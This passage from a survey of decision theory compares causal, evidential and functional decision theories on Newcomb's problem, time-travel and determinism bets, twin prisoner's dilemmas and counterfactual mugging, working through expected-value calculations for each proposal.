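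Gallow also gives a case in which Stern's formula has a plainly bad result. You can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. The formula has you update on an intervention that makes you $100 richer. Given that intervention, you will be $100 richer whichever sum you take, so the formula permits taking the $1.

In the 2024 paper, Stern replies that this agent can be sure that the prophecy will come true because of her own choice. On his account she is not making a genuine choice, so the standards of rationality don't apply and it doesn't matter what she does. This avoids bad advice only because it recommends neither option. But the agent can take either of the two sums of money in front of her, and it is hard to believe that nothing counts in favour of the larger one.

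The three methods give these recommendations:

| | Hitchcock | Stern | Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Medical Results 1 | Smoke | Smoke | Abstain, if little else blackens lungs |
| Future Medical Results 2 | Abstain, if cancer is bad enough | Smoke | Depends on what you expect to do |
| Fallen Door | Kick | Don't kick | Don't kick |

Hitchcock changes when the agent updates, Stern changes what the agent updates on, and Gallow keeps the update the same but corrects the supposition. All three then average the values of the outcomes in the usual way, so none of them changes the decision rule.

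Gallow, by contrast, treats updating on all the evidence first as part of CDT itself, and so counts the other two formulas as rivals to it. He has good grounds for this in Hitchcock's case. Two people could agree that choices are interventions, that the sticker has no influence on the toy and that the oracle is reliable, and still disagree about where to put the sticker, because only one of them counts good news about the toy as a reason. Meek and Glymour had hoped to reduce the dispute between EDT and CDT to a question about what a choice is, but here the dispute remains even if both sides answer that question the same way.

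### Time travel and the missing thumb

The philosopher Nikk Effingham argues in a 2020 book on time travel that the right choice changes when information arrives from the future. He thinks that in Newcomb problems with time travel, a causal decision theorist should one-box, and for causal reasons.

One of Effingham's cases, taken from Daniel Nolan, concerns an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find. You badly want a certain statue. A copy of tomorrow's newspaper reports that a person with one thumb found it. Everyone at the dig seems to have both thumbs, you have hedge clippers, and you value the statue more than a thumb. Effingham says you should cut off one of your thumbs.

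Effingham's argument starts from a bet. A time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather in 1930, before the grandfather has had any children. A bookmaker offers ten million to one that he will succeed. However healthy, determined and well armed he is, you should not take the bet, because success would be contradictory. Something will stop him, even if it has to be an extraordinary accident. Effingham concludes that, for the purposes of choice, a world where something impossible happens is always more remote than even the most improbable possible world.

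This principle can make an act seem to produce events that it has no physical connection with. Suppose you can trick an enemy into trying to use a time machine that works perfectly, and only a very improbable virus could kill him before he switches it on. Tricking him has a utility of −20 for you, his death 1,000, and his success −10,000. Going by the ordinary chances, you should not trick him. But Effingham has argued separately that nearly all backward time travel is impossible. So if you tricked the enemy, the virus would kill him, and the trick is worth 1,000 − 20 = 980. Effingham regards the virus's dependence on the trick as causation, or as a substitute for it. He therefore keeps the decision rule but changes the account of what would happen under each option.

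Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that the argument doesn't show that cutting off a thumb would cause you to find the statue. If the newspaper is right, you would not find the statue with both your thumbs intact. But for cutting off a thumb to *cause* the discovery, it must also be true that you would find the statue if you cut one off. The principle about impossibility doesn't support that, because some other person with one thumb could find it.

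Effingham could add that everyone else at the dig will certainly keep both thumbs, so that the newspaper's report would imply that you are the finder. But then you might as well learn directly that you will find the statue and will have lost a thumb by then. According to the reply, the natural response is to be pleased about the statue and sorry about the thumb, and not to use the clippers. If impossibility sometimes affects what a causal decision theorist should do, that effect does not depend on time travel.

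This part of the reply is convincing, but Bourne and Caddick Bourne go further. They consider a predictor who receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent takes, and argue that a causal decision theorist could still reasonably choose both, because she might reach for both boxes and accidentally end up with only the opaque one and its million. But in this case her act causes the record, which determines what is in the box. If such an accident has probability e, trying to take both boxes is worth $1,000(1 − e) + $1,000,000e, which is less than $1,000,000 for any e below 1. CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as it does in any other case of backward causation.

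They don't aim to show that two-boxing is correct. They think each side in a Newcomb problem is rational by its own standards and looks absurd by the other's, and that looking absurd is embarrassing but not an error. They are equally tolerant of someone who keeps following the objective chances when a crystal ball contradicts them, whom Price calls a "mad-dog objectivist". In Foreknown Loss, such a person would accept the bet because the coin is fair, although she knows that it will land tails and that she will lose $50.

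## Counterfactuals on which the past would have been different

To handle foreknowledge, Gallow keeps CDT's formula and corrects the account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Someone who wants CDT to recommend one-boxing can try the same approach. Suppose an agent takes one box and finds the million. If she had taken both, would she have had $1,001,000 or only $1,000? CDT's recommendation depends on the answer, and people can disagree about it even if they agree that her choice does not influence the prediction.

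### Two readings of "if I took both boxes"

Stalnaker and Lewis explained counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds. For Stalnaker, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest world where A is true, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. Lewis did not assume that there is always a single closest world, so he required that some world where A and C are both true be closer than any world where A is true and C is false. Neither definition specifies which similarities matter.

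McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred teeters on the edge of a high roof and then steps down. An onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. A friend replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Both remarks sound right. The onlooker imagines changing only what Fred does, whereas the friend holds Fred's character fixed and so also imagines a net below. Lewis called the friend's kind of statement a *backtracking counterfactual*, because the speaker reasons from a different act back to a different past.

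"If I took both boxes" can be read in two ways. On the standard reading, the agent holds the past fixed, so the opaque box would contain whatever it actually contains. On the backtracking reading, she holds the accuracy of the prediction fixed, so the predictor would have predicted her choice and left the opaque box empty.

Gibbard and Harper's formula weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals, and it can be used with either reading of those counterfactuals. On the standard reading, which holds the past fixed, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

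Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the prediction is right. On the backtracking reading, if it is right, it would also have been right had she chosen differently. So the probability that the being would have predicted one box is 0.99 if she took one and 0.01 if she took both, which gives one-boxing an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

EDT gives the same figures, but only because the being is equally good at recognising one-boxers and two-boxers. If it were better at recognising one than the other, the agent's overall confidence in its success would differ from her confidence given a particular act, and the two calculations would give different amounts. Both readings use the same option variable and decision rule.

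### Which reading should guide the choice

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), Terence Horgan defended one-boxing by arguing that counterfactuals are vague enough to allow both a standard and a backtracking reading, and that the backtracking one is right for an agent facing the boxes. She is nearly certain that she will get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, but on the standard reading she must also consider outcomes that she is nearly certain won't occur.

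Ordinary English gives some support to counterfactuals on which the past would have been different. On the standard reading, the predictor would have made the same prediction whatever the agent chose, so one of these two sentences must be false: "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted that" and "If I were to take both, the predictor would have predicted that." *Two-boxing is irrational* calls this implausible as a claim about English, since one of the sentences would be false even if the predictor were always right.

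Dorst argues that the being's reliability itself requires backtracking. If the agent thought the being was often wrong in nearby possible worlds, she could hardly be confident that it was right in hers. Dorst concludes that it must be right in nearby worlds, including the closest one where she chooses differently. But the being can be right in the vast majority of nearby worlds and still be wrong in that one. On the standard reading, the closest world is the same as the actual one until shortly before the act, and then the agent chooses differently. Few nearby worlds are like that, so errors in them hardly affect the being's reliability.

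Dorst also points out that some facts about the past depend on present choices without being effects of them. If you go to the zoo today, it was true a year ago that you were one year away from going to the zoo, but if you stay at home, it wasn't. A counterfactual can therefore hold without causation. This does little to support one-boxing, though, because the fact about last year is partly a fact about today, whereas a fact about what is in a box is not.

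Even if the backtracking sentence is true, it need not be a reason to act. Fred's friend may be right that Fred would have jumped only with a net below him, but it would still be a terrible mistake for Fred to jump in order to have a net there. The sentence describes what his jumping would indicate about the street, but to decide whether to jump, Fred needs to know what is already in the street. For this reason, Lewis thought that only the standard reading describes the effects of an act.

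John Martin Fischer uses a similar separation to defend two-boxing. He thinks a two-boxer can accept the backtracking sentences and still rely on the dominance argument. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) replies that Fischer's argument is ingenious but fails. A two-boxer who followed Fischer would at least have to revise or abandon Gibbard and Harper's formula, since entering the backtracking probabilities into it yields one-boxing.

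Horgan's argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. He wants the agent to disregard worlds where the being is mistaken, on the grounds that they are so unlikely. A two-boxer agrees that they are unlikely, but she uses them to work out what her act would add to the money already in the box, and for that purpose their probability doesn't matter. Insisting that it does matter amounts to saying that acts should be judged by what normally accompanies them, which is the question in dispute. The two-boxer can't simply assume that two-boxing is right either, but she can cite cases like Fred's, where nearly everyone agrees that backtracking gives bad advice.

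The one-boxer also needs a rule for when to use backtracking counterfactuals. In Nozick's example, a son might say, "If I chose baseball, I would not have had the gene." If that sentence guided his choice, he would choose baseball over scholarship to avoid an inherited disease. So a defender of Horgan must explain why the agent should hold fixed the being's success but not the correlation between the gene and the career.

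### Two definitions of a free choice

In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) formally models the two readings and traces them to different ideas of freedom. In his notation, f(w, A) is the world closest to w in which the agent does A, and "A > Q" is true in w if Q is true in f(w, A).

A choice has *independent* free choice if everything outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from the choice could reach without exceeding the speed of light, would have been the same whatever the agent did. For any statement Q about that region, and for every option A,

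Q is true if and only if A > Q is true

The prediction is such a fact, so the agent could always have made it wrong, and she should take both boxes. *Contingent* free choice requires only that the agent could have acted otherwise, in the sense that there is some world where she does. The past may be different in that world. This leaves room for a further assumption, that the prediction is correct in every possible world:

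A > the being predicted A

The agent should then take one box. Fourny regards this as a form of CDT because it uses counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities. He denies that it involves any influence on the past and considers the two solutions equally rational given their assumptions.

His model makes the disagreement precise, but it doesn't help an agent decide which definition applies to her. Its consequences are also harder to accept in another of his examples. A baker, Peter, can give Mary a loaf, which she can then pay for or not. Both get 0 if he keeps the loaf, and both get 1 if he gives it to her and she pays. If she doesn't pay, he gets −1 and she gets 2. With independent free choice, Mary wouldn't pay, so Peter keeps the loaf. With contingent free choice and perfect prediction, Peter hands it over and Mary pays, because if she had not been going to pay, he would have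 known and kept it. But Mary is already holding the bread when she reasons this way, like someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box and leaves the $1,000 so that the million will be there.

### When the past and the laws determine the act

So far the standard reading seems better suited to choice, but it faces a difficulty if the laws of nature are *deterministic*, meaning that the laws and the state of the world at one time together fix everything that happens at every other time. *Decision-making under determinism* describes an agent deciding whether to raise her arm. She has no influence on the past or the laws, so she should hold both fixed. But together they allow only one of her options. If she is going to lower her arm, no possible world has the same past, the same laws and a raised arm.

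On Lewis's account, the closest world where an agent raises her arm matches ours until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle" occurs, an event that violates the laws of our world, such as the firing of a neuron that did not actually fire. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem would therefore have the same contents whichever choice the agent made, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a bet that exploits this choice. Suzie, who is certain that determinism is true, must either raise or lower her hand, and each movement is a bet on a proposition D. D is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

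| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suzie's choice has no influence on the state of the world in 10 million BC. On the standard reading, D would therefore have been just as true or false if she had moved her hand the other way. If d is her credence in D, then

- raising: $10d − $1(1 − d) = $11d − $1
- lowering: $1d − $10(1 − d) = $11d − $10

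Raising is better by $9 whatever the value of d, so CDT recommends it. Yet anyone who raises her hand is sure to lose $1, because D is false whenever someone does so, while anyone who lowers it is sure to win $1. A bookmaker could repeat the bet with someone who keeps raising her hand and win $1 from her each time.

On a reading that holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, D would have been false if Suzie had raised her hand and true if she had lowered it. Raising is then worth −$1 and lowering $1, so the same formula recommends lowering. Ahmed doesn't consider this a defence of CDT, because he thinks a theory that used backtracking counterfactuals "would not deserve the name". He also notes that the agency theory of causation, which Price defends, would yield the right bet, but only by making every human action a cause of events in the distant past.

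The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, in which many philosophers are content to take both boxes. But everyone Ahmed has asked about the bet, in seminars and pubs, would lower their hand, including causal decision theorists. The case also requires belief only in determinism, which many sensible people accept, and not in a fantastic being.

A causal decision theorist might answer that a person whose acts are determined has no free choice. Ahmed responds with a version that uses chancy laws. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that some past state occurred if Suzie lowers her hand, and 20% likely if she raises it. Raising wins $3 if the state occurred and loses $1 if not, while lowering wins $1 if it occurred and loses $3 if not. CDT favours raising by $2, although people who raise lose 20 cents on average and people who lower gain 20 cents. This version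 is less persuasive than the original because it is an ordinary Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and two-boxers already have a response to such problems.

### Changing only the counterfactuals

Suzie's bet doesn't require as much backtracking as Horgan wanted. Cian Dorr proposes that in the closest worlds the laws hold without exception and the past differs only in microscopic detail. If Suzie had raised her hand, the particles of 10 million BC would have been arranged slightly differently, and D would have been false. But if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, large objects such as the million dollars would have stayed where they were. On this view, CDT recommends lowering the hand and still recommends taking both boxes.

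Dorr's account also handles a related case of Ahmed's, in which the agent bets $1 on or against a deterministic theory that she is almost certain is true. On Lewis's account, if the theory is true and she bets on it, she would also have won by betting against it, because betting differently would have required a miracle, which would have made the theory false. Betting against the theory is therefore at least as likely to win as betting on it, and CDT permits it however strong the evidence for the theory is. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) attribute this result to the usual way of assessing such counterfactuals rather than to CDT itself. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, she would have lost by betting against a true theory, so CDT no longer permits that bet.

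The problem returns if the bet is changed slightly. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment has the agent bet on whether the laws, together with the state the world was *actually* in yesterday, determine that she lowers her hand. On Dorr's account, the laws would have been the same had she acted differently, and the proposition always refers to the actual past, so its truth doesn't vary with her act. By CDT, raising her hand is again worth $9 more than lowering it, so she raises it and again loses $1 for certain.

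Keeping the past fixed fails in one bet, and keeping the laws fixed fails in another. Two further proposals keep the decision rule and try to avoid choosing between the past and the laws. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* develops an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. McNamara argues that what a counterfactual means depends on the context, as in Fred's case, and builds a version of CDT that takes this into account.

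### Changing what the agent considers

Other repairs keep ordinary counterfactuals but restrict the possibilities to which an agent applies them. Joyce's (2016) is the most conservative. According to Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), he denies that Suzie has a decision to make. She has described her situation so that each state of the world allows only one act, so she is "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". She can try to find out what she will do, but she can't ask what she should do. Joyce allows that some choices in a deterministic world are real decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, can limit the states she considers to rain and no rain, neither of which determines what she does.

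If Suzie gives some credence to indeterminism, Joyce has her evaluate her options only on the supposition that indeterminism is true. This removes the deterministic worlds from consideration but leaves the counterfactuals and the rule unchanged. The results are sometimes strange. In an example from Kment, an agent is nearly certain of determinism. She can bet on it, which pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or against it, which costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she ignores the deterministic worlds, she bets against determinism to gain $1.

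Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, *Selective CDT*, removes fewer possibilities. For each act, the agent discards the outcomes that she knows would violate the actual laws. She then rescales her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to one, and calculates expected value as usual. Suzie knows that she can't lawfully raise her hand and win $10, or lower it and lose $10. The remaining outcomes are −$1 for raising her hand and $1 for lowering it, so she should lower it.

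Sandgren and Williamson insist that this isn't EDT. The agent drops the $10 prize because pursuing an outcome that the laws rule out is futile, not because raising her hand would be bad news. In Newcomb's problem, a mistaken prediction breaks no law that the agent knows of, so she keeps every outcome and takes both boxes. But if she knew that the laws guaranteed a correct prediction, the same procedure would remove the outcomes with mistaken predictions and favour taking one box. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that causal decision theory can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, though its inventors had hoped it would.

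Selective CDT can also discard too few outcomes. In another of Kment's cases, a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising your hand wins $1 if D is true *or* the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if D is true *and* the coin landed tails. Winning and losing are both consistent with the laws of nature, whichever you do, so Selective CDT removes no outcomes. It values raising at $0.60d + $0.40 and lowering at $0.60d, so it favours raising by 40 cents. But if you raise your hand, D is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If you lower it, D is true, so you win if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

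Kment makes a more general change. He thinks an agent evaluating an option should assume that the facts she can't influence, including the past and the laws, leave that option possible. She then asks what would result from it if all those facts were as they actually are. Raising a hand is possible only if D is false, so raising is worth −$1. Lowering it is possible only if D is true, so lowering is worth $1. In the case of the coin, the same assumption makes raising worth 40 cents and lowering worth 60.

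This changes more than the counterfactuals. The agent still averages values weighted by probabilities, but the probabilities she gives the past now vary with the act she is evaluating. Lewis's formula uses the same weights for every act, which is why evidence about the past could not affect the choice. Selective CDT departs from the formula in the same way, but only after the agent has found an outcome that she knows to be unlawful. Kment describes his theory as a hybrid. It agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and with CDT when she is certain that they don't.

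Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the being is right 99% of the time and the box is as likely to be full as empty. An agent who is certain that her choice is determined values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If she is certain that her choice is undetermined, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, even if she thinks that the past and the laws give one of the acts a 99.99% chance. Kment accepts this jump in values. He points out that the same change, from certainty that her choice is undetermined to certainty that it is determined, also raises her credence that the box is full, on the assumption that one-boxing is possible, from 50% to 99%.

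The jump matters even to people who are certain of neither view. Let x be the agent's credence that her choice is determined, and suppose she thinks each act equally likely whether or not it is. One-boxing is certainly possible if her choice is undetermined, and possible with probability one half if it is determined. On the assumption that it is possible, her credence in determination is therefore

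w = (x/2) / (1 − x/2) = x / (2 − x)

The same holds for two-boxing. One-boxing's advantage is $979,000w − $1,000(1 − w), which is positive when x is above about 0.2%. Hardly anyone is 99.8% sure that the past leaves their choices open, so on Kment's theory nearly everyone should take one box. A causal decision theorist who adopted the theory to save Suzie a dollar would have to give up two-boxing for almost every real agent, although the choice has no more influence on the box's contents than before.

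## Non-causal links: when choice and prediction share an algorithm

Variables can be connected without being causally related. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit always change together, but neither causes the other, because they are two descriptions of one quantity. If the prediction and the choice are connected in a similar way, a causal graph will omit the connection even if every arrow in it is correct.

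In reply to Spohn, Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, adds "epistemic contours" to Pearl's causal graphs to represent non-causal knowledge, and concludes that the agent should take one box. He considers this solution more intuitive than Spohn's and closer to Nozick's story, in which the agent's intention plays no part.

A non-causal link between the act and the prediction, written B — P, can support one-boxing only if it still holds under do(B). Pearl's double-headed arrow, B ↔ P, would not, because it stands for a common cause that the graph omits, and do(B) cuts the arrow from that cause to B. The link between temperature scales does hold, since nobody can set a room to 20°C without also setting it to 68°F. If a similar link held between B and P 99% of the time, CDT's formula would give $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, with the same decision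 rule and option variable as before.

The theorist must then explain which correlations justify such a link. If all of them do, the formula gives the same results as EDT, and the son in Nozick's medical example should choose baseball. The temperature scales are a special case because a definition links them, but no definition links a choice with someone's earlier prediction of it. A more promising idea is that the same computation may produce both the choice and the prediction.

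### Logical nodes

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048, and you haven't done the sum yourself. If you see 7336 on one, you can be almost certain that the other shows 7336 too, although neither display affects the other. The calculators may have common causes, such as a shared design, but you could know everything about their construction without having worked out the answer. For someone in that position, the displays remain correlated given all their physical causes, which violates the causal Markov condition.

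A *logical node* repairs the graph. It is a variable that stands for the output of a computation, wherever that computation takes place:

display 1 ← value of 6288 + 1048 → display 2

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, applies this idea to decisions. His agent thinks of her decision as the output of a computation and compares what would follow from each output. Call the output L. If the being makes its prediction by working through the same computation, the graph is

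M ← B ← L → P → M

This graph has the same shape as Spohn's, with L in place of the intention B\*. Intervening on L changes both the act and the prediction, so one-boxing is better. Yudkowsky notes that people can use such diagrams without adopting his rule for choosing. A two-boxer could accept the graph and still apply do(B), which deletes the arrow from L to B and leaves the prediction unchanged.

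Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like his medical example, where choosing the dominant option seems clearly right. Yudkowsky answers with a story about a gene that disposes people both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it. Chewers still die more often overall, because most of them have the gene. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself in advance would bind herself to take one box, but would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum.

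Part of this difference is due to timing, since a binding resolution comes before the prediction but after the gene. If the being had predicted from the agent's genes alone, binding herself to one box would gain her nothing either. The logical node adds a difference that does not depend on timing, because a predictor, unlike a gene, may work out what the agent's reasoning will conclude.

### Functional decision theory

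In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop the idea into a general theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Many things can compute the same function, so when she supposes a different output, she supposes that it changes wherever the function is computed, as Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

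Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, and they count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other. If the Paris calculator were green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

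The formulas for CDT and FDT differ only in the variable inside do( ):

- CDT: U(b) = Σₘ Pr(M = m | do(B = b)) × m
- FDT: U(b) = Σₘ Pr(M = m | do(L = b)) × m

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's formula favours two-boxing by $1,000, whereas intervening on L favours one-boxing. The being works out L correctly 99% of the time. Under do(L = one box), the agent takes one box, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Under do(L = both boxes), she takes both, and the probability is 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

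An agent who follows FDT knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even so, she should not take both, because to consider doing so she has to suppose that her function returns "both boxes", in which case the being would probably have predicted that and left the box empty.

FDT has the same recommendation as EDT here, but the two theories disagree when a correlation does not come from a shared computation. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, an FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. Another case concerns a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

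- there are no termites and she will pay
- there are termites and she will not pay

EDT recommends paying because, once the homeowner has the letter, paying proves that the house is sound. FDT and CDT recommend refusing. Let t be the probability of termites. If the homeowner's function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t) on average, because she then gets the letter only when there are no termites. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000t on average. Her decision affects when she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites.

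Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT goes wrong in Death in Damascus. Suppose that Death predicts perfectly, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and that fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent evaluates each city as if changing her own location would leave Death's unchanged. On Joyce's account of how she could reach a stable state of mind, she ends up about equally confident of going to either city. She then values her options as if she had roughly an even chance of surviving, although she is certain that she will die. She refuses to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give her a real 50% chance, because she calculates that it adds nothing. This is a more serious objection to CDT than losing money in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's own beliefs imply that the coin is worth about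 $500,000 to her.

### Causal decision theory with entanglement

The online exchange about what "CDT" covers began with a proposal called causal decision theory with entanglement, or CDT+E. Its authors wanted to reach the same conclusions as Yudkowsky's theory by a more exact method. They treat an agent as a function a(s, d), which takes the agent's beliefs s and a decision problem d and returns an act. Two agents are *entangled* over d if they would do the same thing given the same beliefs:

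a₁(s, d) = a₂(s, d) for every s

This is an equivalence relation. Every agent is entangled with itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if a₁ is entangled with a₂ and a₂ with a₃, then a₁ is entangled with a₃. It therefore sorts the decision-making nodes of a causal graph into separate classes. A CDT+E agent chooses as follows:

1. For each pair of nodes, she looks for a proof that they are entangled, by comparing their programs without running them.
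2. She finds the class N₁, …, Nₖ that contains her own decision.
3. For each option b, she sets every node in that class to b and calculates the expected payoff as usual.
4. She chooses the option with the highest value.

Comparing programs without running them avoids the endless regress that would arise if two agents each tried to simulate the other. The formula in step 3 is

U(b) = Σₘ Pr(M = m | do(N₁ = b, …, Nₖ = b)) × m

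If the being predicts perfectly by running the agent's program, the class contains both B and P. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

The formula does not fully follow from the definition, because entangled agents act alike *given the same beliefs*, but the formula gives every node in the class the same output. If one agent knows something that the other doesn't, they may act differently. The agent would then have to choose a rule that assigns an act to each set of beliefs. The paper seems to allow for this when it says that the agents act in concert "subject to" their respective beliefs.

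The authors describe CDT+E as a conservative extension of CDT. In logic, an extension of a theory is *conservative* if it settles no question that the original theory could express but left open. CDT+E fails even the weaker requirement of agreeing with CDT where CDT already gives an answer, because the two theories disagree about how many boxes to take. CDT+E is conservative in two other ways. It adds no backward arrows, and if the agent is entangled with nothing else in the graph, her class has one member and the formula is the same as CDT's. If she is entangled with something else, CDT+E changes the option variable, since she evaluates her options as if she set the prediction as well as her act.

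The prisoner's dilemma shows what the larger class can achieve. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. An agent following CDT defects, because the twin's choice does not depend causally on its own. Two CDT+E agents who know each other's programs can prove that they are entangled, so they compare only the outcomes in which both do the same thing, and cooperate. If an agent finds no such proof, it defects. That may happen often, since two programs can look very different yet always give the same output, and no general procedure can determine whether they do.

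A case known as *counterfactual mugging* proved more difficult. The being tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being pays you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the being asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, but paying now only loses you $100.

Under the definition above, your choice and the being's prediction of it belong to the same class, but the agent whom the being imagines receiving $1,000 is outside it because that agent faces a different situation. The paper concludes that you would refuse to pay. It also considers *strong* entanglement, which requires two agents to act alike in every decision problem. This puts the imagined recipient in the class, and the paper concludes that you would then pay. But strong entanglement fails between agents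 who differ even trivially, for instance if only one of them likes chocolate, so it prevents some useful cooperation. A further definition is not transitive, so it does not sort the nodes into separate classes.

One reader pointed out that the argument does not seem to need the imagined recipient. That is right, because someone who receives $1,000 has nothing to decide. The result depends on whether the agent takes the coin toss into account. If she accepts that the coin landed tails, setting both the choice and the prediction to "pay" is worth −$100. If she calculates as though she had not yet learned this, the same settings are worth $450. Enlarging the class changes neither figure.

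MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who relies on statistics, knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor runs no copy of the agent's program, so under CDT+E the agent is the only member of her class and takes both boxes. MacAskill argues that FDT most naturally gives the same advice, and so would favour two-boxing for most ways of predicting a choice, even though the appeal of one-boxing was meant to support FDT.

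Supporters of FDT can accept this advice. A Scot who takes both boxes will not change a prediction that depended only on her nationality. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the prediction was based on this, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so even EDT recommends taking both. MacAskill's objection is stronger if the agent doesn't know which statistics the predictor used. Her choice may then be good evidence about the prediction even though she and the predictor share no computation, and FDT does not support taking one box just because one-boxers are usually rich.

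### The decision or the rule behind it

The coin in counterfactual mugging suggests that FDT makes more than one change to CDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an additional parent, its *mechanism*, which determines its probabilities given its other causes. The mechanism of the act B is the agent's decision rule, R_B, which specifies what she does in response to each thing she might observe. The mechanism of the prediction, R_P, depends on that rule:

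B ← R_B → R_P → P, and B → M ← P

CDT intervenes on the decision and FDT on the rule. If O is whatever the agent has observed, the two quantities are

- CDT: the expected value of M given do(B = b) and O
- FDT: the expected value of M given do(R_B = r)

Unlike do(B), do(R_B) affects the money through the prediction as well as the act. FDT also leaves out O, which makes it *updateless*, meaning that it selects a rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed. A third difference, not shown in the formulas, is that the arrows in FDT's graph may represent logical as well as physical dependence.

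MacDermott and colleagues combine these features in different ways and compare the results. In their version of the transparent-box problem, the being fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
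| FDT that uses observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even though its graph contains only physical causes, because its option variable is the agent's rule rather than her act. Logical arrows matter for the twins, whose shared source code is a physical common cause of both rules. Changing how one copy of the code turns into a rule doesn't change the other copy's rule, so the agent can suppose that both rules change together only if she treats the twin's rule as a logical consequence of her own.

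Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. He compares decision theory to experimental science, where a researcher varies one thing and observes the effects. If the act varies, taking both boxes leaves people $1,000 richer, but if the decision theory varies, a theory that recommends one box makes people richer, as it does for Sjölander's policy-maker. Both results concern causal effects, so Greene thinks one-boxers need not reject the causal account of expected utility.

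However, the result for updateless CDT requires the agent's rule to be a single variable. In a graph of physical causes, the rule is a state of her brain or program at some time. Like an intention, it divides into an earlier and a later stage, and setting the later stage does not change the prediction. A logical node does not exist at a particular time, so it has no such stages. The logical reading therefore matters even in Newcomb's problem for an agent who is already standing at the boxes.

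Leaving out observations makes FDT's advice hardest to accept. With transparent boxes, an agent whose rule is to take both boxes when she sees the million can expect $11,000, because the being will probably leave the second box empty. If her rule is to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million and take it otherwise, she can expect $990,010. But FDT requires her to leave the $1,000 even while she is looking at the million.

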